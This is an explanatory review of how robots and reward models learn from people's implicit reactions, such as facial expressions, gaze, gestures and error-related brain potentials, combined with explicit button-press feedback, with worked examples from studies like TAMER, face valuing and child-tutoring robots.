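# Combining implicit social cues with explicit feedback when people teach robots

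## Explicit feedback, implicit cues and the ways to combine them

Interactive robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a robot improves its behaviour while a person watches it or works beside it. The person can teach deliberately by pressing a button, demonstrating the task or correcting a movement. Most people also react without meaning to teach, for example by smiling or sighing. In *Towards Better Robot Learners*, Candon (2025) describes a robot that passes ingredients to a person assembling a pizza. The robot has general knowledge of how to make a pepperoni pizza, but it has not learned that this person likes to put the pepperoni on before the cheese. It hands over the tomato sauce first, and the person presses a "good job" button. Later it hands over the cheese too early. The mistake seems too minor for the "bad job" button, so the person presses nothing, but rolls their eyes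 and moves an ingredient to the side.

A robot that learns only from the buttons learns just that the sauce was right. Anyone in the room could see the complaint about the cheese, but the buttons didn't record it.

Explicit feedback is any signal that a person gives on purpose to teach the robot, such as a button press, a demonstration or a correction. An implicit cue is a reaction that the person does not necessarily intend as teaching, such as a facial expression, a glance, a change of posture or a tone of voice. Fusion is any rule that combines the two to determine what the robot learns.

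### How a robot learns from a person's evaluations

Much of the work on combining these signals builds on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from numerical ratings. The state is what the robot can register about its situation at a given step, for example which ingredients lie on the worktop and which are already on the pizza. An action is a move the robot can make in that state, such as passing the mushrooms. The reward is a single number that rates what happened. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy. Later rewards usually count for less in that total, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts for 0.81.

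Ordinarily a programmer writes the reward function, and the robot tries actions until it finds a policy that collects as much reward as possible. But nobody can write that function in advance for a preference the person has never stated. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) has the person supply the evaluations instead. Its framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns a model of H(s, a), the feedback this trainer would give to action a in state s. After each action, the trainer may signal approval or disapproval. The program compares that signal with the feedback it had predicted and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. When the trainer gives no signal, the model stays the same, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped teaching.

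A TAMER agent looks only one step ahead, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already weighed an action's long-term effects before giving feedback, so the feedback judges the action directly. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) describe VI-TAMER, a variant that relaxes this restriction. The agent first learns to predict the trainer's feedback, then computes values from those predictions with a discount factor close to 1.

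Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) showed in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that the method can work on a physical robot. Their robot, Nexi, had wheels and could turn, drive forward or stay still. The trainer used a presentation remote, with one button worth +1 and another worth −1, to teach it five behaviours, including driving up to an object and keeping a conversational distance from it. The algorithm was the same for all five, and only the button presses and the way the trainer moved the object differed. Driving up to the object took about 27 minutes of active training. The only trainer was the paper's first author, so the study doesn't show how well a novice would do. Even he had trouble with timing, because the program credited each press to whatever the robot had been doing between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because he was mistaken about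 which action was under way or what the robot could sense.

### What presses and reactions offer

Pressing a button to give feedback is a burden, so people tend to do it rarely. Candon notes that explicit feedback takes mental effort, interrupts the interaction and distracts people from their own part of the task. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problems with button presses and comparative labels, and adds that they make these methods hard to use when the robot needs feedback often or in real time. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon recalls a laboratory study in which people played a version of the video game Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot and could rate its help during the game. They gave little feedback because they were busy playing. People also tend to press less often as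 a session goes on.

A button press has a fairly clear meaning. Someone who presses "bad job" is rating the robot negatively, but the press doesn't show which other action would have been better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) reports that human teachers give more praise than punishment, so the absence of a "bad job" press is weak evidence that the robot is doing well. Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. If so, the same behaviour would earn less approval later in the session.

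Unlike explicit feedback, reactions go on throughout the interaction and take no extra effort from the person, but they are hard to interpret. In one of Candon's recordings from the same game, a player looks conspicuously upset and confused because she has just lost a life for the first time and is wondering where her spaceship went. A robot might mistake her expression for a judgment of its last move. Reactions may also come late or in anticipation of an event, and the same smile can express satisfaction or frustration.

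A robot therefore needs a decoder, a model that estimates approval, reward or error from a recorded reaction. Its output, usually a number or a probability, is the decoded reaction. How well a fusion rule can use facial expressions depends on how accurate this output is.

### Learning from faces alone

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested how well a machine could learn a task from facial reactions alone, without button presses. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi follow a deliberately imperfect route around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Each viewer's pay rose and fell with the taxi's score, which gave them a reason to care. The researchers said they were recording the viewers' reactions for research but didn't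 say how they would use them.

Software extracted facial muscle movements and head motion from the video. A neural network then learned to predict the probability of each of the three rewards from a short window of these features. The window extended past the event because some reactions come late. The network received no information about the taxi or the grid, so that it could later be used for other tasks.

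Before training the network, the six authors watched the recordings with the meaning of the events hidden and tried to rank the three kinds of event from the viewers' faces. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing, their mean score was 0.21. Only one of them, who scored 0.57, did better than chance by a statistically reliable margin. So the faces do contain the information, but most people cannot read much of it from them. The trained network did reliably better than chance on new episodes from viewers who were in its training data.

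The live test used ten new viewers. As each one watched, the agent updated its belief about which events were good and drove accordingly. It earned more than a random policy would have in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up giving the most weight to a reward ranking that leads to the best driving. A random policy is a weak baseline, and Cui and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They also applied the network to a robot arm sorting cans from other objects. With scores averaged over the observers, its ranking of eight recorded attempts correlated with the true ranking at 0.70. These observers had all watched the taxi as well, so the result supports transfer between tasks but doesn't test transfer to new people.

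Cui and colleagues expect reactions to carry less information than explicit teaching in the same amount of time, and to be harder to interpret. They did not test this, since nobody in their experiments taught with buttons for comparison. The conditions also favoured reading reactions by camera, because the viewers sat in an isolated room with their attention fixed on the agent, while a person making a pizza looks at the dough. If they are right, reactions are a poor replacement for button presses but may still be a useful supplement, because people produce them anyway. Cui and colleagues present the two as complementary.

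### Social cues and other implicit signals

The person in the pizza scene rolled their eyes and moved the ingredient aside, both without pressing a button. The eye roll is a social cue, a signal that people read in one another's faces, gaze, posture or tone of voice. Moving the ingredient is an action in the task itself. Researchers often call both "implicit feedback", along with brain responses and response times. Much of the evidence on fusion comes from signals other than social cues, and those results may not hold for smiles and frowns.

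The brain response that robot researchers use most is the error-related potential, or ErrP. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, define it as an electrical potential on the scalp that a person generates involuntarily when they perceive an error. Electrodes record it as part of an electroencephalogram (EEG). Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, reviewed more than a decade of work and concluded that a decoder can detect an ErrP from a single occurrence, without averaging over many repetitions. Achanccaray and colleagues found thirteen studies of ErrPs in human-robot collaboration, with average detection accuracies ranging from 54%, which is close to chance, to 87.2%.

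An ErrP is harder to fake than a smile, and it is specific to errors, whereas a frown may be about anything. It still needs interpreting. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* notes that ErrPs follow a person's own mistakes as well as mistakes they observe in a machine. If the pizza maker drops the olives, the electrodes may register an error even though the robot did nothing wrong. The person also has to wear the electrodes, which is much more of a burden than glancing at a camera.

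Task actions, such as reaching for the pepperoni before the cheese, reveal a person's preferences about the pizza whether or not they have any opinion of the robot. Response times are less direct evidence of preference. A person who takes a long time to choose between two options probably likes them about equally, and a quick choice suggests a strong preference.

Whether a signal is implicit or explicit depends on what the person intends, and a recording does not always show that. Cui and colleagues note that in several earlier studies of learning from faces, the experimenters asked participants to teach with their expressions. A smile given under that instruction is a deliberate signal, closer to a button press than to a spontaneous eye roll. Candon told AIhub that she is also unsure how to classify speech, since "good job, robot" in a sarcastic tone does not mean that the robot did a good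 job.

### Roles a cue can play

The most direct way to use a cue is to add the decoded reaction to the robot's other rewards. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) applies this to a seven-jointed robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. The arm received a sparse task reward plus the brain signal, which had an adjustable weight, and no button presses were involved. It learned faster than it did from the sparse reward alone, but whether it also succeeded more often depended on the weight. Knox and Stone had argued against merging human feedback with programmed reward, on the grounds that the two contain different information.

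A cue can also serve as evidence about what the person wants. The robot considers several possible sets of preferences and gives more weight to those that would make the observed behaviour likely. Cues that arrive before any button press can supply the prior, the starting belief that later presses revise. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for the pizza task, with the person's own task actions as the implicit signal. If the person adds sauce when cheese was also within reach, the robot uses that choice together with the button presses to infer a single set of preferences.

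In a third arrangement, the cue sets a confidence weight, a number that determines how much a piece of feedback changes the robot's estimate. In 2025, Candon described this as planned future work, in which implicit feedback would "qualify" explicit feedback. For instance, a "good job" from someone who was looking at their phone when the robot acted might change the estimate less than one from someone who was watching.

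A cue can also prompt the robot to ask for a correction. The cue then affects when the robot asks, but need not change its estimate. Candon suggested to AIhub that a visible reaction might be a good time to request explicit feedback. In the pizza scene, the robot would respond to the eye roll by asking whether it had passed the wrong ingredient, then learn from the person's answer. If the robot misread the person's face, the person would only have to answer a needless question, whereas adding the same misreading to the reward would change what the robot learns.

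## Using button presses to teach a system what a reaction means

To learn from an eye roll, a robot needs some link between the eye roll and the person's opinion of what it just did. A programmer can supply that link in advance, for example by deciding that every smile is worth +1. But people show approval in different ways, so the programmer may be wrong about a particular person. Alternatively, the person's own button presses can supply the link. The button is then the only source of reward, and the face is something the robot observes, like the position of an object. If the person often presses "bad job" shortly after frowning, the robot learns that a frown predicts that press. If another person frowns only when concentrating and no press follows, the robot doesn't learn that association.

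A robot that has learned to recognize a person's reaction as a warning can change course before the person reaches for the button. Ideally, some presses at the start will make many later ones unnecessary.

### Face valuing

Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, tried this on a simulated task from prosthetics. Artificial hands often have a fixed set of grips, and the wearer has to select the right one for each object. In the simulation, an object appears and the learning program, or agent, starts at a station where it can switch grips or move forward. After leaving the station, it can only move forward or back. The episode ends when the agent reaches the object with a grip that the user accepts. The agent chooses an action every tenth of a second, and a perfect agent needs 11 steps.

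The user has one button. Pressing it gives the agent a reward of −5 and forces it to return to the station. Every other step, including finishing the task, earns 0. The user can therefore give only negative feedback, and the agent does best by never provoking a press.

A webcam films the user's face, and software locates 68 points on it. Veeriah and colleagues kept the 23 points around the eyebrows and mouth and converted their positions into features by tile coding. The program lays four overlapping grids of 10 by 10 squares over the possible positions of each point and records which square of each grid the point is in. It uses several grids because with only one, a tiny movement across a line would look like a complete change. This gives 23 × 4 × 100 = 9,200 features, of which 92 are switched on at any moment, one for each point in each grid. Each feature has a weight for every action,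 and an action's estimated value is the sum of its weights for the features that are switched on. Similar smiles switch on mostly the same features, so a slightly new smile gets values close to those of a familiar one.

The agent's only other input was a constant term. It had no information about which object was in front of it or which grip it was holding.

The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning method that revises its estimates after every step. Q(s, a) is the estimated total of future rewards if the agent takes action a in state s, where the state here is the user's expression. After the step, the agent has a reward r, a new expression s′ and a next action a′. It then makes this update:

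Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate and its old one. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one, and γ is the discount factor. The parameter λ sets how much of each correction is also applied to earlier steps.

Alonso (2019), in *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing*, used α = 0.5, γ = 1 and λ = 0 in a later version of the task, and those settings keep the arithmetic short. For simplicity, treat each expression as a single state and let all values start at 0. Suppose the agent moves forward with the wrong grip while the user is frowning, and the user presses the button. The reward is −5, and the only action now open to the agent, going back, still has a value of 0. The update is:

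Q(frown, forward) = 0 + 0.5 × (−5 + 0 − 0) = −2.5

On a later attempt the agent moves forward while the user's face is neutral. The user starts to frown, and the agent happens to take another step forward. Nobody has pressed anything, so the reward for the first of these steps is 0. But that step led to a frown and another forward move, a combination already worth −2.5:

Q(neutral, forward) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 − 2.5 − 0) = −1.25

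The frown has now lowered the value of an earlier move without a press at that moment, but only because an earlier press had given the frown a value. As teaching goes on, moving forward without an encouraging expression becomes a poor choice. Moving forward under a smile rarely leads to a press, so its value stays near 0. As one would expect from these values, Veeriah and colleagues observed that the agent switched from grip to grip until the user gave what they call a "go ahead" expression, and then moved towards the object.

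In the original face valuing experiment, only the button had a number fixed in advance, but *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes face valuing as mapping expressions to predefined numbers.

### Results with familiar and new objects

Veeriah and colleagues compared this agent with another Sarsa(λ) agent that had the same button but could not see the user's face. The second agent received only ID numbers for the current grip and object. The user taught both agents without being told which was which, although the first agent's habit of waiting for a smile may have revealed its identity.

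In the first experiment, the number of grips and objects varied. The face-valuing agent learned faster in most settings, and in the harder ones it also needed fewer button presses. With only two grips, the comparison agent did better because it could quickly learn the few pairings from presses alone, while the face-valuing agent first had to learn what the user's expressions meant.

The second experiment used five grips and a new object in every episode. Over five runs of 15 episodes each, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times per run for the face-valuing agent and 623.6 times for the comparison agent. The face-valuing agent received 78% fewer presses, about 9 per object instead of about 42.

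Much of that gap comes from the choice of comparison. The other agent received only an identity number for each object, and no number ever repeated, so nothing it learned about one object helped with the next. The right grip was the one as wide as the object, so an agent given the object's width might have learned a rule that covered all of them. Veeriah and colleagues did not include such an agent, or one that received both the face and the object. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a view of the face adds for a robot that can also recognise what it is holding, which is the more realistic case.

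The face-valuing agent avoided the problem of new objects because it learned to rely on the user's reactions and learned nothing about the objects themselves. That works for any object, but the user has to watch and react every time. In the pizza example, a similar robot would hold up one ingredient after another until the person smiled. It would hand over the right ingredient, but by the next evening it would still not have learned that the pepperoni goes on before the cheese.

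The study also had only one user, who was well trained. Veeriah and colleagues asked this person to show pleasure or displeasure through simple, repeatable expressions that were easy to tell apart. Expressions made on request are explicit feedback, so the user was in effect giving two explicit signals, and the agent used the button presses to learn what the expressions meant. It learned quickly, but whether it could do the same with the faint, irregular expressions of someone thinking about something else remains untested. Veeriah and colleagues call their results preliminary. They expected a physical robot to draw stronger expressions from people than their simple simulation did, but they had not tried one.

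### A version with hand gestures

Alonso tracked the user's right hand instead of the face. A motion sensor measured how far the user had rolled the hand. The program recorded one range of angles as a thumbs up (1) and every other position as a thumbs down (−1), so a resting hand could count as a thumbs down. These values were inputs, not rewards. As in face valuing, the only feedback that counted as reward was pressing a key to show disapproval, in this case the space bar.

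The task was again to choose a grip, now with a simulated robot arm, four grips and two object sizes. Alonso compared three agents, each over three runs of 15 episodes. All three knew the current grip, one also received the gesture, and another also received the object's size. The gesture agent needed about half as many button presses as the agent that knew only its grip, and about as many as the agent that knew the object's size.

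The halving is weak evidence, because the agent with neither gesture nor object size could not have learned the task properly. The object changed at random between episodes, and nothing in that agent's input distinguished the large one from the small one. The comparison with the agent that knew the object's size is more useful, and suggests that a clear signal from the user can stand in for a missing measurement of the object. But the agent that knew the size finished in fewer steps and, once trained, no longer needed the user, whereas the gesture agent still needed the thumb signal. Alonso classes the gestures as implicit feedback, but a thumbs up is very deliberate, so we can learn little from the experiment about reactions that people don't intend as teaching.

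### Predicting key presses from faces in a museum

Face valuing learns what one person's expressions mean while that person is teaching. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* instead collects button presses and facial expressions from many people and trains a decoder afterwards. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 taught agents to play a version of Super Mario. The agents learned with TAMER, Knox and Stone's framework. Each visitor taught for up to 15 minutes, pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval, while a camera recorded their face. The researchers kept the data from 498 participants.

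The study had four conditions. In two of them, the researchers told trainers that both their key presses and their facial expressions would train the agent, though only the key presses did. In two conditions, the screen also showed a leaderboard that ranked the trainer's agent against those of family members or friends playing in the same room.

For the decoder, the researchers cut out the video from one second before each button press to one second after. They trained a neural network to classify each press as positive or negative from its clip. There were about 207,000 presses, split almost evenly between positive and negative. The researchers always tested the network on people whose faces were not in its training data.

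| Condition | Told that faces would train the agent | Leaderboard | Share of presses classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 66% |
| Facial expression | Yes | No | 70% |
| Competitive | No | Yes | 73% |
| Competitive facial expression | Yes | Yes | 78% |

Guessing would have been right about half the time. Telling trainers to use their faces raised accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points, and their mouths moved more, which suggests that they exaggerated. The leaderboard raised accuracy by 7 or 8 points. This is encouraging for using spontaneous reactions, because people who cared about the outcome had more readable faces than people who were only asked to be expressive.

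In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) reported that trainers who thought their faces counted pressed the keys about as often as the others. Their agents ended up playing slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance. The instruction therefore made faces easier to decode but did not replace key presses. However, the agents did not respond to faces, so trainers could not have discovered that a smile was enough and had little reason to press less.

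The researchers then tested whether the decoder's output was good enough to teach with. They replaced each recorded key press with the network's guess and trained new agents on the result. In the condition with the most readable faces, these agents scored about 10, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the true sign of each press. Both scores are modest, since finishing a level earns 100 points. In the other three conditions, learning from decoded faces was only a little better than learning from random feedback. At 73% accuracy, the decoder produced too many wrong signals for the agents to learn much.

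Part of the shortfall comes from reducing each reaction to a plus or a minus. In all conditions, scores rose early and then fell because trainers moved on to teaching tricks that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms. Agents that learned from the original feedback, which also had a strength, recovered, while those that received only the correct sign did not. Even a perfect decoder that predicted only the sign would have had the same problem, and the researchers suggest predicting the strength of the feedback as well.

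The simulation also relied on key presses for timing. The network interpreted the trainer's facial expression only when the trainer had pressed a key, so it never had to distinguish feedback from other expressions. A robot designed to work with fewer presses would have to do this constantly. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether facial expressions help when the trainer doesn't press a key.

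### Gaze as an input to language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a similar design, with stated preferences in place of button presses. They have people compare two answers to the same question and train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The difference between the scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer one answer over the other. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that people prefer it is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns a higher chance to the choices people made.

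In 2024, Kiegeland and colleagues used eye-tracking data to build sets of preferred and rejected texts. The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) credits that work as the first to combine gaze with explicit feedback for this purpose. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, then made gaze an input to the reward model. Their system, GazeReward, receives the text of an answer and measures of how people read it, such as the total time their eyes rest on each word. Human preferences remain the labels. On one collection of conversations, the best version raised the share of correctly predicted preferences from 65.5% to 71.5%. On another, where predictions from the text alone were little better than chance, the share rose from 53.3% to 62.4%.

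However, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used existing models to predict reading times from the text in these tests, because tracking people's eyes is expensive. Such predictions contain nothing about how a particular person reacted to the text. The gain may reflect general knowledge about how people read, but it is not evidence that a reaction adds to an explicit judgment. The same applies to the follow-up by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026). *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, since readers also take in text beside the word they are looking at. This raised accuracy from about 69% to about 75% with one method of adding the predicted gaze data, but by only about 2 points with another.

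Real reactions gave a smaller and less certain benefit. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and webcam gaze from 59 online workers as they questioned chatbots and rated the answers. Explicit feedback is scarce for chatbots, as it is in robot teaching, and only 1–3% of chatbot users ever click a thumbs up or down. Models that had only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred in 55% of cases, while a model that used the recorded behaviour reached 64%. The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test data. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

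The mouse data mattered more than the gaze data, largely because people have to scroll through long answers. When Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to improve eight small language models, quality rose by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale with the mouse data, but by only 0.19 when they added gaze. They suspect that their reward model fitted noise in the webcam recordings. The model also needs people's reactions for every prediction, so people would have to read each new batch of answers before it could score them. GazeReward avoids this only because it uses artificial gaze data.

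### When the presses or the expressions mislead

All of these systems learn what a reaction means from explicit feedback, so mistakes in the feedback become mistakes in the decoder. If a user notices an error late and presses the button after starting to laugh about it, the system associates the penalty with the laugh. If this happens regularly, the robot will learn to stop whenever the user is amused. More data will not correct this, because the new presses come just as late.

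Missing presses do similar damage in face valuing. A TAMER agent learns nothing from a step without feedback, but a Sarsa(λ) agent counts it as a reward of 0, which is the best reward available when the only button subtracts 5 points. Suppose an earlier press has given carrying on during an eye roll a value of −2.5. The next three times, the person rolls their eyes but doesn't bother to press, and nothing bad follows. With the settings used above, the value shrinks to −1.25, then −0.63, then −0.31, and the robot learns to ignore eye rolls. It would miss the pizza maker's complaint about the cheese in the same way, because the complaint seemed too minor for a press.

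Getting clean labels can take a lot of care. In the museum study, the researchers discarded the data of 63 visitors, most of whom had misunderstood the instructions, interrupted their relatives, or got stuck and alternated between the two keys at random. A robot in someone's kitchen would have no researcher to remove such presses before it learned from them.

Even if every press is accurate, the meaning of an expression may not last. Someone who smiles at every correct grip on the first day may stop once the hand has become routine. The face-valuing agent would then keep switching grips when no smile came. Because the only button signals disapproval, the user could not approve the right grip and would have to keep pressing until the agent valued switching grips even less than moving forward. An agent that keeps learning can at least recover this way, though it needs a new round of presses.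 A decoder trained once on other people's faces, like the one from the museum, spares each new user the initial presses, but it cannot learn that a particular user smiles when annoyed.

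## Adding decoded reactions to the reward

A face-valuing agent has to learn from button presses what a frown means. Other systems skip that step. Their designers decide in advance which reactions are good and which are bad, and the robot adds the decoded reaction to its other reward:

total reward = other reward + λ × decoded reaction

Decoded reactions can be added to a reward from a person who presses buttons, or to a task reward written by a programmer, such as 1 point for reaching a goal. Only the first case combines reactions with explicit feedback. In the second, a good result shows that reactions help a robot that nobody is deliberately teaching. None of the main systems of this type, built between 2007 and 2025, adds reactions to button presses. They either add reactions to a programmed task reward or use them as the whole reward.

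The weight λ (unrelated to the λ in Sarsa(λ)) sets how much a reaction counts compared with the other reward. Suppose a "good job" press is worth 1 and the decoder's output runs from −1 for clear displeasure to 1 for clear pleasure. The pizza maker rolls their eyes at the early cheese without pressing anything, and the decoder scores this −0.6. With λ = 0.5, the robot receives 0 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3 for that step. With λ = 0, the robot would learn nothing from the eye roll, and with λ = 2, the −1.2 penalty would outweigh a "good job" press.

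The right λ also depends on how often each signal arrives. People press a button only now and then, while a camera can supply ten readings a second. If the decoder scores a relaxed face at 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each reading adds 0.05 to the reward, so a face that stays relaxed for ten seconds adds the same reward as five button presses.

### From facial rewards to separate estimates

In an early experiment with facial expressions as reward, published in 2007, Broekens had a simulated robot learn either by itself or with extra reinforcement from a person's expressions. Broekens reported that the expressions helped, though the thesis on this line of work has the more cautious conclusion that affect can help learning "in some cases".

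People often react late, and sometimes they don't react at all. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, list Broekens' experiment among those that allowed for neither problem. They simulated both problems, using programs as observers for an agent that had to find its way through a maze or drive a taxi. An observer gave +1 for a move that brought the agent closer to its goal and −1 for any other move. In the tests with delay, 30% of the feedback arrived at once, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. The observers also gave no feedback on some moves, and in some tests they stopped giving feedback altogether after 30 episodes. The agent also received a programmed task reward, which in the maze was −0.01 per step and +1 at the goal.

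Arakawa and colleagues compared four learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), learned from the task reward alone. A second DQN learned from the sum of task reward and feedback. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, learned from feedback alone. DQN-TAMER used both signals but never added them into one reward. It estimated Q from the task reward and, separately, H(s, a), the feedback it expected for an action. It combined them only when choosing what to do, by taking the action with the highest value of

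α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1. After every step, the program multiplies α_h by 0.9999, so the influence of the feedback halves about every 6,900 steps, and eventually only the task reward counts.

With prompt feedback, the DQN that learned from the sum did better than the DQN without feedback. With delayed feedback it lost this advantage, because it credited each piece of feedback to its latest move. If it took a good step and then a bad one, the praise for the first often went to the second. DQN-TAMER spread each piece of feedback over several recent moves and did better, even though it assumed the wrong pattern of delays. It also kept improving after the observer left, whereas Deep TAMER stagnated. DQN-TAMER differed from the summing agent both in how it handled delay and in keeping two separate estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate estimates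 contributed.

Only one part of the study involved a real face. A small wheeled robot learned to find its way through a physical maze while a camera filmed a person watching it. The decoder sorted the person's expressions into eight categories, and the program counted happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. The decoder got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but Arakawa and colleagues report that the robot still learned well. They give no figures for the same robot without the camera, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the facial reactions helped. Nobody pressed a button during the demonstration, and although the formula could include a third estimate learned from button presses, they did not try one.

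### Tutoring robots that learn from a child's face

A smile is at best a sign that a maze robot is going the right way, but keeping a child happy and interested is one of the goals of a tutoring robot. Two studies used this idea with Tega, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear.

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, had Tega play a Spanish vocabulary game with children aged 3 to 5. Software scored each child's face for engagement, from 0 to 100, and for valence, from −100 for a very negative expression to 100 for a very positive one. The reward was:

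r = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

The first term rescales valence to run from 0 to 100. If a child had a valence of 20 and an engagement of 70, the robot's reward would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66. The robot could observe whether the child had answered correctly, but correct answers did not count towards its reward. It used the reward to learn when to act excited, thoughtful, frustrated or tired, and when not to react.

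Over two months, some children played with a robot that learned in this way and others with one that kept its starting policy, which mostly mirrored the child's mood. The analysis covers 18 of the 34 children, nine in each group, because the others attended too few sessions or did not follow the English instructions. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the groups did not differ significantly in either session alone. These valence scores came from the same software as the scores the robot was learning to raise, so the result shows that the robot got better at raising them, but not that the children learned more Spanish. Gordon and colleagues do not compare the two groups' vocabulary.

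The study also shows that the weights can determine what the robot learns. Engagement made up 60% of the reward and valence 40%. Among the robot's non-verbal behaviours, only a yawn changed engagement significantly, and it lowered engagement while raising valence. If a yawn raised valence by 5 points and lowered engagement by 4, the reward would fall by 0.4 points. With the two weights swapped, the reward would rise by 1.4 points and the robot would learn to yawn.

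Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, made the child's learning part of the reward. Tega and a child told each other stories, and the robot learned how difficult the words and grammar should be for that child. Its reward was:

r = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

Both scores ranged from −100 to 100. The engagement score was higher when the child's face was more active than usual for that child, but it was positive only if the child had answered the robot's question. The learning score depended on what the child repeated when retelling the story. The robot received −100 if the child used nothing from a sentence, 0 for familiar words in simple grammar, 50 for either a new word or harder grammar, and 100 for both.

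Park and colleagues included engagement in the reward so that the robot would not always choose the hardest story. The learning term limits the opposite problem, in which the robot only entertains. If an excited child answers the question but retells nothing, the reward is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. The robot can still receive 50 points when an excited child repeats only familiar words in simple sentences.

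The study compared 22 children who had a personalised robot, 22 whose robot followed a fixed sequence of difficulty, and 23 who had no robot. Two children in the fixed group moved away before the end. At the start, all three groups got about three quarters of the target words wrong. After the sessions, the error rate was 51% with the personalised robot, 61% with the fixed one and 75% without a robot. The difference between the two robots was statistically reliable. But no robot learned from the learning score alone, so the contribution of the children's faces is unknown. The policies were also far from settled, since each robot had tried each of its 120 combinations of situation and action fewer than four times on average.

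Neither study combined reactions with explicit feedback. The children's answers and stories showed what they had learned, but the children never rated the robot.

Both robots received reward for the child's current expression, however long it had lasted. Akalin and Loutfi describe a chess companion robot by Leite and colleagues that instead received reward for a change in the child's mood. The program estimated the probability that the child was in a positive mood before and after the robot gave support, and the difference was the reward. The robot received no reward if a cheerful child stayed that way. Akalin and Loutfi also warn that people's social signals change slowly, which can affect how long a robot takes to learn.

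### Reward from recorded brain signals

A robot arm with a sparse reward is rewarded only for completing a task. If it never completes the task by chance, it has no success to learn from. A dense reward guides the arm at every step, but someone has to design it for each task. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* tests whether error-related potentials could provide this guidance instead.

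In the test, a simulated arm had to pick up a can among four obstacles and carry it to a goal. The decoder estimated the probability p that a two-second stretch of EEG contained an ErrP, and turned it into a reward:

r_ErrP = 1 − p

If the decoder was 80% sure that the person had seen a mistake, the arm received a reward of 0.2. The program combined this with a preset reward for success and a penalty for collisions. Again, the person gave no explicit feedback.

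During training, the program replayed brain signals to the decoder from an earlier experiment in which 12 people had watched a real robot, so nobody was watching the arm itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiment, describes the same arrangement. The program must have had some rule for selecting which of the arm's moves to match with a recording of a reaction to an error, but neither text explains how this worked. If the rule used information the program already had about the best path, the experiment mainly tests how noisy a dense reward can be before it stops helping.

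The comparison was with two other arms. One had only the sparse reward for success and the collision penalty. The other also had a dense reward, written by hand, for staying close to an ideal path. Their success rates were:

| Training steps | Sparse reward | Sparse reward plus ErrP | Hand-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50,000 | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 50,000–100,000 | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| 100,000–150,000 | 0% | 39% | 54% |

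The decoded signal clearly helped an arm that almost never succeeded without it. Kim calls the results comparable to the dense reward's. In the last phase, the average was 15 percentage points lower than with the dense reward, but the results varied so much that this gap may not be reliable. The decoder was useful even though it was right 70–90% of the time for most people.

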